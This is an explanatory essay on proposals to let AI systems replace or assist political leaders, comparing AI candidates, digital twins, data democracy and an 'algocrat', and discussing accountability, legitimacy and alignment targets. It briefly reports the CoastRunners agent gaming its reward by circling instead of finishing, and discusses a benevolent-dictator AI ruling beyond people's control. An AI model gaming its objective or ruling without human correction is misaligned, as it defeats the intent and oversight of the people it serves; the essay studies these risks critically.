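# Could AI systems that analyse society replace political leaders, and how could they be aligned with collective interests?

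## What it would mean for an AI system to replace a political leader

A political leader, such as a mayor, member of parliament, minister or president, holds public office and makes decisions that bind everybody in a town or a country. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues describe democracy as a system in which the people hold political power, which in modern states they use mainly by voting for representatives. Since the late 2010s, philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have debated whether artificial intelligence (AI) could take over some or all of what those representatives decide. Some have in mind software that stands for election, while others describe a single system that uses data about a whole society to govern it.

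The usual argument for replacing political leaders with AI is that it could use more information than they can. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) gives the example of a parliament setting tax rates and public spending. A small group of people can't digest all the economic data and the pleas of millions of individuals, so they make educated guesses. The paper argues that an autonomous government could use all of that information to find the best rates, provided that somebody can verify its goals. Another argument is that people in office get tired, deceive themselves and sometimes take bribes. The philosopher Theodore Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, counts these failings among the reasons why people want to replace politicians with machines.

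Both arguments treat a politician as someone who picks policies, which is only part of the job.

### What leaders do besides choosing policies

According to Lechterman, an elected official negotiates with other officials until enough of them accept a compromise, manages a staff, sits on committees, attends ceremonies, runs for re-election, and meets the people a policy would affect to find out what is wrong and what the government might do about it. Summerfield and colleagues also mention public speech, in which elected leaders explain their decisions and try to justify them. Lechterman thinks a chatbot might be able to answer constituents' questions, draft bills and cast votes. He finds it conceivable that an advanced AI agent could do the whole job, even better than most humans, but not that a chatbot could do it without supervision. He had rudimentary chatbots in mind, so his judgement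 of what AI could do is now more dated than his list of duties.

Some of these duties would disappear along with the office. If one system set the income tax for a whole country, it would have no fellow officials to bargain with and no committees to sit on. But bargaining helps legislators settle disagreements. Members for farming districts and members for cities want different taxes, and after weeks of trading concessions they agree on a rate that a majority will vote for, though hardly any of them would have picked it. Without bargaining, the farmers and the city dwellers would still disagree, and the system's designer would have to make a political choice by writing a rule in advance to settle their disagreement.

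Re-election campaigns are similar. They take time that a minister could spend on the budget, and an AI system wouldn't need them, but they also lead up to an election in which voters can remove the minister. Lechterman points out that because representatives have to compete for their constituents' approval, they are in principle accountable to all of them equally. A proposal that removes campaigns therefore needs another way to provide that accountability.

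The view that politics is a craft goes back to Plato. On this view, a good politician knows legislative procedure, can find the right expert on almost any subject, negotiates shrewdly and has unusually good moral judgement. If that is right, a machine that processed citizens' preferences with perfect accuracy would still do only part of the job of the politician it replaced.

### Four forms of the proposal

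Proposals differ a good deal in what would replace the leader. The simplest keeps elections and parliament as they are and enters an AI system as a candidate for an existing office. The system runs against human candidates, voters can question it about its positions before the election, and if it wins, it takes a seat among human colleagues.

In *Augmented Democracy*, the physicist César Hidalgo instead proposes giving each citizen a personal software agent, or "digital twin". The twin would learn from its owner's answers and corrections, and from data such as reading habits and purchases, and would predict how the owner would vote on each bill before parliament. Adding up the predictions for a bill would give an estimate of how it would fare if everybody voted on it directly.

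Jamie Susskind, a British barrister, imagines a "data democracy", in which the data that people produce anyway (where they travel, what they buy and search for, even their metabolic rates) would supplement or replace votes. A central system would combine this data into a detailed and constantly updated account of what the public wants. In Susskind's version, politicians consult this account when they legislate. Lechterman goes further, letting an AI system propose the policies or carry them out.

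Lechterman adds the "algocrat", a system that rules by its own judgement of justice and the common good. He imagines it forming that judgement by drawing on everything ever digitised, from Confucius to restaurant menus. It would have access to citizens' preferences but would decide for itself which of them deserve weight. He offers the algocrat as a thought experiment for testing arguments for democracy and doesn't recommend building one.

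The people behind these ideas are mostly more cautious than summaries of them suggest. Lechterman describes Hidalgo's proposal as one to replace all politicians with personal agents. Hidalgo, asked whether he wants to replace actual democracies, answers no. He proposes unofficial experiments whose results bind nobody, and at the time he thought the technology was not yet good enough to build competent digital twins. Susskind has a reservation too, which he takes from John Stuart Mill: taking part in politics develops people's faculties, and according to the review in E-International Relations' *Future Politics* he accepts that citizens would lose this if their data took part for them. In an essay that followed his book, the Berggruen Institute's *Digital Technology and Government*, he also wrote that electing robots to parliament, or submitting the will of the people to one superintelligence,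 was nowhere near. (That was a forecast from the late 2010s, and AI has moved quickly since.)

Berdoz and Wattenhofer go further than Hidalgo or Susskind, replacing elections with reliable alignment mechanisms. Their system estimates the results of each available action, asks a group of citizens how satisfied they would be with those results, and picks the action that scores best under a fixed formula. This is closer to data democracy than to the algocrat because the choice depends on citizens' own ratings, but the system asks for those ratings instead of inferring them from shopping and search histories.

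### How much to hand over

Two proposals of the same form can still differ in how much power they leave with people. The standard terms for this difference come from the debate about military drones. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher adopts them from the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale and applies them to public decisions, with his own example of software that selects people for tax audits. A system that sets a tax rate would be an equally good example.

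Suppose the system calculates each year what the basic rate of income tax should be, and this year the result is 22%.

- With a human *in the loop*, 22% is a recommendation. Nobody pays it until parliament has voted for it.
- With a human *on the loop*, 22% takes effect on a set date by itself, but parliament can override it.
- With humans *out of the loop*, 22% takes effect and parliament has no say.

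Being in the loop differs from being on the loop in what happens when people do nothing. If parliament fails to act, the old tax rate stays when parliament is in the loop, but the new rate takes effect when it is on the loop. This difference matters more than it may seem to, because legislatures are often busy or deadlocked. A parliament that is on the loop and can't form a majority gives up control of the tax rate without deciding to.

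Having a human in the loop may also achieve very little, because daily practice may not match the formal rule. One suggestive case comes from Poland, where AI software recommended how to allocate resources to maximise employment and clerks reviewed the recommendations. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* reports that the clerks questioned fewer than 1% of them. This figure alone doesn't show that the clerks were careless. The recommendations may have been good, or the clerks may have lacked the time to check them or the means to tell good ones from bad. Danaher worries about the last possibility. If a system relies on factors too complex for humans to understand, the people in or on the loop are badly placed to second-guess it, whatever their formal powers.

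Delegation also varies in how many decisions the system gets. Hidalgo describes a dial that a society could turn, from a world in which one decision in a million goes to the digital twins to one in which most do. In the Carnegie Council interview *Future Politics, with Jamie Susskind* (2018), Susskind framed the issue by subject matter, asking which areas of public policy, if any, are fit for AI to decide. A modest answer is to start where people are already absent. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) gives the example of local government proceedings, which most city residents have no time to attend even though the proceedings affect them a great deal. An AI system aligned with a resident could speak for that resident there. The paper expresses doubt about replacing human participation altogether, even with systems robustly aligned with their users.

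The proposal that "AI should set the tax rate" is too vague to assess. It could mean that parliament reads an AI's forecast before it votes, or that parliament loses its power to tax.

### Alignment, algocracy, accountability and legitimacy

Four terms come up constantly in this debate, and writers do not all use them in the same way.

*Alignment* is the match between what an AI system pursues and what it ought to pursue for the people it serves. A tax system built to maximise revenue might do so flawlessly and still be misaligned if people wanted a decent living standard and money for hospitals. Berdoz and Wattenhofer give a stricter definition for governments. A system is aligned if and only if it always takes the action that maximises the society's expected welfare, summed over the future, with later periods counting for less. They also want to establish this before the system takes office.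 Under most existing methods, a system counts as aligned until someone catches it misbehaving, but in government one bad decision could do more harm than all the good the system had done.

*Algocracy* is the term most likely to mislead. Danaher uses it for a system in which computer algorithms collect and organise the information behind public decisions, and in doing so structure and limit how people can take part. He says expressly that he does not mean a machine takeover of government. He builds on the sociologist A. Aneesh, for whom prices shape what people do in a market, laws and regulations in a bureaucracy, and algorithms in an algocracy. The three can overlap. A tax office that picks its audits by software is already partly algocratic in this sense, even if it keeps all its officials, and Danaher thinks that even this mild kind can threaten the legitimacy of public decisions. Lechterman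 uses the same word for outright rule by an AI system, so an argument against one kind of algocracy may not work against the other.

*Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) adopts the public administration scholar Mark Bovens's definition of *accountability* as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament or a court. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For example, a finance minister who sets a ruinous tax rate has to answer questions in parliament and may lose the job. Publishing an AI system's code would satisfy only part of this definition, because it would give the forum information without providing for questioning or consequences.

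Danaher defines *legitimacy* as the property that a coercive public decision process must have to exercise authority over people rightfully. Some philosophers think a process earns it by producing good results, others think it depends on how the process treats people and lets them take part, and Danaher thinks both count. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a process has that property. Lechterman reports that in a 2021 survey of several countries by researchers at IE University in Spain, 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support exceeded 75% among Chinese respondents and was 40% among Americans and 31% among Britons. These figures are now old, and they measured only how attractive people found the idea. A majority can favour a system that has no right to rule them, just as people can resent a tax that a parliament has the right to levy.

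### Three questions for any proposal

Anyone designing or judging one of these systems first needs to know whether it is a collective procedure or a benevolent dictator. A collective procedure, such as voting, is a fixed, published method for turning many people's inputs into a decision. A benevolent dictator means well, but it decides by its own judgement and stays in power whether or not the people it rules want it to. The algocrat looks like a dictator on this test, and Hidalgo's digital twins look more like a procedure. The classification depends on how citizens' inputs actually affect the outcome, whatever the designer calls the system.

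Aligning such a system with a society is difficult because people in a society want incompatible things, so there may be no single goal for it to pursue. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, write that there is no established science for choosing what goal to optimise for, and they report doubts about whether anyone should apply optimisation to social systems at all. More data and a better model help only once somebody has chosen the goal.

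Replacing a political leader with an AI system raises the question of who answers for its decisions. Busuioc holds that responsibility necessarily lies with human beings, both in the companies that supply the software and in the public bodies that buy and use it. Susskind makes a similar point in an essay in the Berggruen Institute's *Weekend Roundup*, arguing that behind every digital system is a human designer, owner or controller who decides, or fails to decide, its moral direction. Busuioc, however, was considering systems that inform a human decision-maker, who can still be questioned afterwards. If the 22% rate turns out to be a disaster and no minister chose it, parliament needs to know whom to question instead.

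## Telling a collective procedure from a benevolent dictator

The case for treating an AI government as a collective procedure rests on a comparison with elections. The officials who count ballots don't rule the country, because the votes and the electoral law between them settle who wins. An AI system that set taxes by applying a published rule to everybody's wishes might have no more power than those officials. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

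1. Political decisions should serve the interests of a society's members, fairly combined.
2. Elected leaders see too little of the relevant information, and they have interests of their own.
3. An AI system could take in everybody's situation and apply a published rule to it.
4. People's inputs would then settle each decision, because the system would add no wishes of its own.
5. The system would therefore be a collective procedure, as voting is, and not a ruler.

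The overwhelmed parliament in Berdoz and Wattenhofer's tax example illustrates the lack of information in step 2. Information is also lost earlier, when people vote. Suppose a voter wants lower income tax, more money for hospitals and a bypass around her town. She can only mark one name on the ballot, and nobody can tell from that mark what she wanted. Schneier (2023), in *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks*, calls such a bottleneck "lossy", a term from information theory for a channel that loses part of what people send through it. Schneier and the AI researcher Tantum Collins think AI could remove this bottleneck. In *Democracy on Mars 3*, the Substack writer tantum imagines AI models that would read and combine what any number of people write in their own words, so that citizens would no longer have to fit their views onto a ballot.

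In *Could robots do better than our current leaders?* (2018), the public policy scholar van der Wal lists egotism, tunnel vision and corruption among the failings that a "robogov" might avoid. But he also expects algorithms to be much less useful where information is contested, morally ambiguous or partly hidden, as it usually is in major policy decisions and diplomacy. AI has since become far better at handling messy information, but that doesn't help much with moral ambiguity.

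Even if these complaints about politicians are right, they show only that politicians decide badly. A wise king could fix that just as well as a machine. The claim that AI would be a collective procedure depends on steps 3 and 4, which have received less attention than the failings of politicians.

### Sætra's defence of an AI technocracy

*A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (Sætra, 2020) gives the most developed defence of handing policy to AI. A technocracy is a state in which experts in science and technology hold power. In the version Sætra defends, politicians or the people decide what a good society is, and the technocrats choose and carry out the policies to achieve it. He asks what would happen if AI took over the technocrats' role.

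Sætra's argument has three premises. First, a society should judge policies by its own fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find out what these are. Second, it should carry out whichever policies do best by that standard. Third, AI is better than humans at finding and enacting such policies in certain areas, including engineering and complex economic questions. Sætra assumes the third premise. He did not think the AI of 2020 could do this, and he writes that readers can treat his paper as null and void until some AI can.

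He imagines a "magical decision box" to set technical problems aside. A society discovers a box of unknown origin that accepts goals and constraints and returns policies. In rigorous tests, it does much better than human experts at reaching the goals, and nobody finds a major error. Nobody can work out how it reasons, either. Any remaining objection to using the box must be about something other than the quality of its policies.

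One of the five objections Sætra considers comes from Aristotle, who held that humans are political animals, so people may need to take part in politics to live well. Sætra replies that few people are politically active now, and that representative government has already taken most decisions away from ordinary citizens. He expects an AI technocracy to bring some citizens back into politics, because machines would handle technical policy and people would debate basic values. Someone who can't follow a dispute about marginal tax rates may still have a view on how much inequality is acceptable.

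He gives a similar answer to the objection that people won't regard a government as legitimate if they have no part in it. Everybody would be equally free to debate the society's values, and nobody would have a privileged say in technical policy. He also points to WeBuildAI, a project in which participants helped design an algorithm for a service that transports donated food. The service became more efficient, and people thought its results were fairer. This is encouraging, but the people around a food charity probably agree about its purpose far more than a country's citizens agree about taxes.

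Some people argue that machines have no morality and so should never make decisions that affect human wellbeing. Taken literally, Sætra says, this would rule out self-driving cars, bail software and even brake assist. He adds that a machine without morality has no character for power to corrupt. He thinks the underlying worry is about who is responsible for the machine's decisions, and suggests making the producers legally liable or setting up a human council to control the machines.

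His reply on transparency is the least convincing of the five. He argues that politicians already rely on economists whose reasoning they can't follow, and that a society can judge the AI by its results, as it does economists. But politicians can question an economist, and other economists can check the work. Pournaras and colleagues summarise how Bertsou and colleagues compare rule by human experts with decisions by AI. Both promise efficient decisions based on evidence, but AI can make public decisions harder to understand and question. Judging by results is also slow. A bad tax policy may take ten years to show its effects, and by then many other things will have changed.

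Sætra accepts that the defence works only under certain conditions:

- People must be able to supervise the system's performance and watch for bias and other unintended effects.
- There must be a backup, so that humans can step in if the system fails or if the society wants to use less AI. Sætra mentions the Covid-19 pandemic, which confused many machine-learning models that had learned from normal behaviour.
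- Humans must decide the society's fundamental values and direction, and they must do it democratically. They could keep a parliament with a narrower job, or use new technology to let large numbers of people help shape the algorithms.

These conditions bring his proposal much closer to present-day government than the word "technocracy" suggests. He calls the defence shallow partly because it leaves out bias, discrimination and liberty. He wants the debate early because AI could otherwise spread through government one task at a time without anyone deciding that it should.

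It is less clear that the box would be a procedure. Anyone with access to the ballots can recount an election, but with the box people can check only the goals it was given and the results it produced, not how it got from one to the other. Sætra therefore makes a fair case for AI as an expert adviser with unusual powers, but a much weaker case that an AI government would be like voting.

### Competence and incorruptibility

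Another supporting argument starts from what citizens can demand of anyone who has power over them. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan (2011) imagines three juries. The first finds the defendant guilty without having paid attention to the trial, the second because of a conspiracy theory, and the third because the defendant is a Muslim. Brennan argues that nobody has a duty to accept such a verdict and that the state has no right to enforce it.

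He draws from this the *competence principle*, under which it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, as a result of a decision made by incompetent or morally unreasonable people, or made in an incompetent and unreasonable way. He applies it to police officers, judges, bureaucrats and politicians, since they too make weighty decisions that people can't escape. Most controversially, he applies it to voters, and so argues for restricting the vote to citizens who are competent enough.

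Brennan's paper is about human voters, but a defender of AI government could use its argument. If parliament sets tax rates by guesswork and an AI system could set them competently, taxpayers seem to have a complaint against parliament.

It is less clear whether Sætra's box would satisfy the principle. Brennan judges a decision by how people reach it, not by whether it turns out to be correct. In his example, a doctor prescribes a drug because a witch doctor burned some animal fat, threw in alphabet soup and read the drug's name in the letters. The doctor has wronged the patient even if the drug is the right one, because the method is so unreliable. A well-tested box avoids this problem. But Brennan also insists that *each* decision must be competent. A jury can't excuse one irrational verdict by pointing to its good ones. If the box's reasoning is opaque, nobody can tell which of its decisions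 are irrational.

The principle also doesn't distinguish between a procedure and a ruler, since a competent dictator who made each decision carefully and reasonably would satisfy it. Brennan concedes that restricting power to the competent is also unjust, because reasonable people can object to any particular way of deciding who is competent. He claims only that this is less unjust than letting everybody vote. Reasonable people could object in the same way to any method of certifying a machine as competent to govern.

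The forum post *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI* focuses more on honesty. Keeping a team of 20 people at 99.99% integrity, meaning they almost never take a bribe or deceive anyone on purpose, looks impossible with human oversight alone. Few leaders would agree to be watched around the clock, but designers could build AI systems to be monitored constantly from the start, and could use them to help monitor the humans. The post sets 99.99% as a target but offers no evidence that any system has reached it.

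The post answers three objections. The first is that putting AI into government would make an AI takeover more likely, and the post replies that restricted systems could flag misconduct without having executive power. The second is that AI would make government too complicated to understand, and the post replies that human leaders are already erratic and that consistent systems could make decisions easier to predict. The third is that people might trust the tools too much. The post largely grants this and asks developers to be open about how the tools fail. In the comments, the author declines to recommend replacing top executives with AI any time soon and describes the proposal as "augmenting" what exists. Van der Wal reaches a similar view of AI as a tool that leaders sometimes defer to.

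### Three tests

A definition of dictatorship helps to separate procedures from rulers. The essay by Rama, in *Examining a Benevolent Dictator Artificial Intelligence (BDAI) Takeover Scenario*, uses one from the psychologist Fathali Moghaddam. A dictatorship is rule by a person or clique that the people did not freely elect and cannot vote out. It represses opposition, no independent legislature or court checks it, and its policies follow the ruler's wishes instead of the people's. Most of this concerns two things, where the decisions come from and whether anybody can stop them. Three questions follow for an AI system:

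1. Do people's inputs fix the output under a known rule?
2. Can the people change or end the rule?
3. Does the system itself decide which wishes count?

To be collective, a procedure must get the answers yes, yes and no, as an ordinary vote count does. Two honest teams with the same ballots and the same electoral law will name the same winner. Parliament can amend the law. An official who thinks a voter is foolish must still count the vote.

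The tests leave out good intentions, and Rama's thought experiment suggests why they should. Rama imagines an AI system that performs the functions of the head of state and head of government across all three branches of the state. The system's only goal is the common good, it can't harm humans, and it has unlimited power to enforce its decisions. Even with good motives, it would still be a ruler. Rama notes that people have inferred human dictators' benevolence from their stated intentions or from good results such as economic growth. She cites work by Easterly suggesting that supposedly benevolent autocracies are more often linked with bad results.

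The comparison below considers whether each of the four forms of the proposal is a collective procedure or a benevolent dictator. It also includes Berdoz and Wattenhofer's system, which takes its inputs differently from the others.

| Proposal | Inputs fix the output under a known rule? | Can people change or end it? | Does the system decide which wishes count? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI candidate for an existing office | No | Yes, at the next election | Yes, while in office | A ruler that voters can remove |
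| Digital twins whose predicted votes are added up | Yes for the adding up, less clearly for the predictions | Yes, if owners can overrule their twins and parliament can repeal the scheme | Only when it interprets its own owner | A procedure, if owners stay in control |
| Data democracy in which the system decides | Only with published weights for every kind of data | Depends on the law that sets it up | Yes, once it starts filtering wishes | A ruler, unless a public rule does the filtering |
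| Algocrat | No | Not in the form that Lechterman describes | Yes | A ruler |
| Berdoz and Wattenhofer's system | Yes, given its forecasts | Left open | Only to break ties | A procedure, if people can change it |

The AI candidate is in one sense the mildest form, because it would be one member among many and voters could remove it. But between elections it would use its own judgement, as human members do. Elections are a procedure for choosing rulers, and an AI system that wins one becomes a ruler like the rest. Its defenders therefore can't argue that it merely carries out what people put in.

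If each person's digital twin predicts her vote and a clerk adds up the predictions, she can compare the prediction with her own opinion and correct it. Lechterman describes a more ambitious version in which the twins negotiate to design the legislation. She would then find it much harder to trace how her wishes affected the law, because they would have passed through millions of bargains between machines.

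Data democracy has trouble deciding which wishes to count. Lechterman points out that online behaviour reveals impulse-buying and trolling as well as what people value, and that some people really do want to dominate others. If the system counts everything equally, hatred gets the same weight as the wish for a hospital. If it leaves some wishes out, somebody has to decide which. A legislature could do that in a public law, as it already decides who may vote and what may go on a ballot. If the system decides case by case, it acts much like the algocrat.

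Berdoz and Wattenhofer's design does best on this point. Under the assumptions they make about the formula for combining citizens' ratings, the AI's own judgement can affect the choice only when two outcomes have the same score. It is less certain whether people can change the system. For their guarantees, Berdoz and Wattenhofer assume that the society's members, their ratings of each outcome and the formula stay the same over time. They admit that the assumption about people's preferences is open to challenge. A real society would need a way to amend the formula, because otherwise even a system that applied it faithfully would bind the citizens of 2060 to a rule that other people chose in 2030.

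### The power of whoever writes the rule

People still design a system that passes the tests on paper. They choose the formula, the data and the list of actions it may take, and different choices would produce different taxes. Sætra concedes that putting AI in power in a certain sense puts in power the companies and individuals who create it. Their values enter the system even when they don't intend it, and most of them want to make a profit. He thinks nobody would have reason to object to rule by a box that no human had made, but he wants strong supervision of AI that humans make.

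Political theorists have made the same point about much older technology. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy*, Risse takes up Langdon Winner's argument that a design can establish patterns of power, and gives traffic infrastructure as an example. Roads can help many people and still keep part of the population in subordination, without their builders having to give anyone an order.

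Defenders can reply that the public should make the design choices as well. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes this for AI development in general. When people disagree about how to build a system, somebody has to combine their conflicting preferences into one decision, and at present this usually happens implicitly or not at all. The paper matches each decision that developers make to a problem voting theorists have already studied, such as electing a committee, dividing a fixed amount between several uses, or pooling many people's judgements about a question of fact. In a tax system, citizens might elect the panel that rates outcomes, divide 100 points of weight between growth and equality, and pool their estimates of how common tax evasion is.

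This spreads the designers' power without eliminating it. Somebody still has to list the decisions and pick a voting method for each, and any vote on those choices would need a method too. Elections have the same problem, since a small group had to draft the first electoral law before anybody could vote under it. People mostly tolerate this because later parliaments can amend it. The reply therefore holds only to the extent that people can change the rule. An electoral law also stays the same until parliament publicly votes to amend it, whereas a supplier can change how software behaves with a routine update. A procedure that its supplier can alter without a vote fails the test even if citizens approved the original version.

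A commenter on *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI* suspects that needing thousands of bureaucrats to inform them and carry out their decisions keeps policymakers more accountable and stops some horrible ideas. The post's author disagrees, observing that startups tend to behave worse as they hire more people. The commenter replies that successful startups have survived a competition that selects for good leadership, so growth dilutes that leadership, while governments never went through such a competition and rely on their built-in checks. Neither offers data. But if the commenter is right, a government that automated its civil service would leave whoever controls the rule with far fewer people who could refuse to apply it.

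### Means, ends and a road-safety budget

Sætra wants humans to choose the goals and AI to find the means. This would keep politics in human hands if goals and means could be clearly separated.

Suppose a county council has £10 million for road safety and tells an AI system to reduce the loss of life on its roads as far as possible. (The numbers here are invented.) The system finds two ways to spend the money. Crash barriers on fast rural roads would prevent 20 deaths over ten years, mostly among drivers, with an average of 35 years left to live. Crossings and lower speed limits near schools would prevent 17 deaths, many of them among children, with an average of 45 years left. The system would choose the barriers if it counted deaths, but the crossings and speed limits if it counted years of life, because they would save 765 years and the barriers 700. Both measures fit the council's instruction,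 and choosing between them means deciding whether a child's death is a greater loss than a middle-aged driver's.

The council could settle this in advance by telling the system to count years. But then the system finds that speed cameras on every main road would save 900 years. The cameras would also record where everybody drives, and the fines would hurt poor drivers most. The goal doesn't include privacy or the effect of fines, so the system buys the cameras, and the councillors who would have voted against them don't get a vote.

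Sætra's example has the same difficulty. He suggests that AI could vary speed limits and traffic lights to optimise traffic flow while minimising casualties. Up to a point it could do both, for instance by not holding drivers at a red light when the junction is empty. Beyond that point, faster traffic injures more people, and the system can't set a limit until somebody decides how many minutes of delay are worth one injury avoided. Although Sætra wants to leave the ends to humans, he concedes that technical issues are also political, and that giving them to computers therefore already amounts to a technocracy of AI.

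Better data would improve the estimates of 20 and 17 deaths, but however good the data, the council would still have to decide whether to count deaths or years. In *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, the philosopher Innerarity (2023) rejects the more general hope that AI could take charge of politics if it had better data or more computing power. In a recent interview, UOC's *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, he also challenges the promise that a "democracy of recommendations" would govern more effectively than the ballot box and public debate.

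One decent answer from defenders is that unelected people already make these choices. A highways engineer who prefers barriers to crossings is weighing drivers against children, and usually nobody notices. A published rule would have to state whether it counts deaths or years, and people could then argue about it. This fits Sætra's approach throughout, which is to compare AI with existing governments rather than ideal ones. The answer works only if the rule is published and people can follow how the system applies it. It therefore doesn't support the magical decision box, which would hide the choice better than any engineer could.

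The system could also show the council all three options with their side effects and let the councillors vote. They would keep control of the values, but they would also do much of the job the system was meant to take over, and somebody would still have to decide which side effects to list.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer avoid the division between means and ends. In their system, citizens rate the whole state of society that each action would lead to, so people who hate speed cameras can give a low rating to the future that contains them. This is probably the best answer available, but the ratings are hard to make. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that assuming people can observe and evaluate entire social states is a limitation of their work. Someone rating the camera option would have to imagine the county in ten years, with the lives saved, the fines and the records of everybody's journeys,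 and say how satisfied she would be to live there.

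## Deciding what counts as the collective interest

Berdoz and Wattenhofer's system treats citizens' satisfaction as what a government should promote. Its designers could instead have had it ask people what they think is fair, or measure how long they live, and it might then have spent the road-safety budget differently. Somebody also has to decide whether to ask only the woman who rates the speed cameras, or her ten-year-old son too, since he walks to school along the same roads.

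### Serving the operator and serving everybody

An AI system can do exactly what its operator wants and still harm other people. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, give the example of Mark, who builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network. He learns that it is making political polarisation much worse but doesn't change it. The model has *direct alignment*, because its goals match those of its operator. It lacks *social alignment*, which would require its goals to match those of society and account for the welfare of everyone it affects. If the polarisation had dismayed Mark, the model would have lacked direct alignment too.

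Polarisation here is what economists call an *externality*, an effect on people who didn't agree to it and aren't compensated for it. Korinek and Balwit also mention surveillance, unfair loan decisions and lower wages. A socially aligned system can still have externalities. One that creates a great deal of value but puts some people out of work may still be worth running, as long as society would choose that balance.

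In a government, the operator might be the finance ministry. Its system might raise exactly the revenue the ministry asked for, but do so by taxing diesel so heavily that people in remote villages can't get to work. The villagers would then have a complaint, even though the system did what its operator wanted.

Korinek and Balwit accept that a perfect altruist, who gave everybody's welfare the same weight as their own, could in theory operate a socially aligned AI system. But if the altruist were wrong about what society wanted, or if society changed its mind, the altruist would become a dictator. Korinek and Balwit consider this a significant risk wherever no democratic process can correct the mistake.

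Most operators aren't perfect altruists, and they may have little reason to look for harms that fall on others. Korinek and Balwit therefore think social alignment generally needs outside intervention. They suggest first identifying the harms through impact assessments, like those governments already require before a highway or an airport is built. Pressure from employees and customers can then change what people in a company do, but it influences the company itself less, so laws are also necessary. A legislature can ban a harmful use, or tax it if a ban would be excessive.

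They also want some rules to apply directly to AI systems as well as to the people who run them. Regulators used to find it hard to show that individual loan officers were biased, but they can test a lending algorithm for bias. New abilities may also need new rules. For example, mass surveillance was once so expensive that there was little need for a law against it.

Many of these remedies rely on the state to restrain a private operator. When the state is the operator, a ministry that assessed the impact of its own tax system would be judging itself, so a parliament, a court or some other body that the ministry doesn't control would have to intervene.

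### One decision under six targets

An operator who wants to serve everybody still has to decide what that means. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI system could be aligned with: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Gabriel mostly considers one person and one system, but the list also applies to a city.

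Suppose a city council lets an AI system decide whether to close the centre to cars. The centre has 3,000 residents, and 30,000 cars drive into it every day. Closing it to cars would move much of the traffic to a ring road past flats that house 8,000 people, most of them poorer than the centre's residents.

The council's *instruction* is to bring the pollution reading in the centre below the legal limit. The only monitor is on Market Street, so a system that followed the instruction literally would close Market Street and let the cars use the next street. Gabriel describes a real case in which researchers trained an agent to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and it went round in circles collecting points without ever finishing the race.

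The councillors *intended* to give people in the centre cleaner air, and a system that understood this would close the whole centre. That is an improvement, but intentions can be based on bad information, and these councillors hadn't thought about the ring road. Gabriel adds that systems working much faster than people will face choices that nobody has formed an intention about.

*Revealed preferences* are the preferences that people show by what they do. Thirty thousand cars enter the centre each day, so the system would infer that people want to drive there and would leave it open to cars. But the same behaviour can have many explanations, since some drivers may enjoy driving while others have no bus. The system can also learn only from choices that people have faced, and nobody in this city has ever been able to choose a car-free centre.

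Gabriel's deeper objections are that people choose things that harm them, have preferences about how others should live, and learn to want less when they have little. The tenants on the ring road may never have complained about the noise because they gave up expecting quiet. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences aren't enough for alignment. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats preferences in general as evidence of people's values rather than as the target of alignment.

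*Informed preferences* are what people would want if they were rational and knew the facts. Suppose many drivers wrongly believe that the bus takes twice as long as the car. If they knew that it was just as fast until six o'clock, when the service stops, most would accept closing the centre to cars during the day but not in the evening, so the system would close it from eight until six. Correcting mistaken beliefs doesn't remove selfishness, however. Gabriel cites Hume's view that a person can be fully informed and reason well about means while pursuing any end, including harm to others. A driver may know that his exhaust damages other people's lungs and still want to drive.

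A system that pursued people's *interests* would look at what is objectively good for them, such as health, security, shelter, education, autonomy and social relationships. Because closing the centre moves the fumes from 3,000 people to 8,000, it might leave the centre open and charge for driving anywhere in the city, even if most residents disliked the charge after hearing all the facts. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about the core of human wellbeing than about what it is rational to want. But he points out that an act can serve a society's interests and still be wrong, as when a government punishes an innocent person to prevent a riot.

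Finally, the system could follow *values*, meaning that it does what the individual or society considers morally right. If the city believes that disabled people have a right to reach public buildings, and that nobody should suffer for other people's benefit without compensation, the system would first pay for noise barriers and air filters along the ring road, then close the centre with an exemption for disabled drivers. The same system would produce a different answer for a city that put freedom of movement first.

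Gabriel prefers this last approach because principles can combine the other targets. For example, a system could follow instructions within limits set by people's rights and interests. But choosing the principles is difficult. Gabriel adopts the philosopher John Rawls's idea that reasonable people hold conflicting beliefs about how to live and are unlikely to agree, however much evidence they have. Building one moral doctrine into a powerful system would therefore impose it on people who don't share it.

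He looks instead for fair ways to choose principles. One is to use principles that people already share for different reasons, and his main example is human rights. Rights against violence have wide support, but they don't help a city decide whether to make its centre car-free. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance but have less support. Another way is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. Somebody who didn't know whether she would live in the centre or beside the ring road would probably not agree to a closure that ignored the people beside the ring road. The third way is to vote or add up people's views, which needs a rule for combining them.

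### The general will

Some political thinkers have argued that a people can have a will of its own, separate from the wishes of its members. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau distinguished the general will, which aims at the common good, from the will of all, which is only the sum of private wills. He thought citizens voting on a law should say whether it accords with the general will, not whether it suits them.

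The two questions can produce different majorities from the same voters. If everybody in the city votes for their own convenience, the drivers win and the centre stays open to cars. But a driver who would lose ten minutes a day might still think the city as a whole would be better off without cars in the centre, and if enough drivers think so, it closes to them. A data democracy would mostly find the will of all, because records of where people drove don't show what they think is good for the city.

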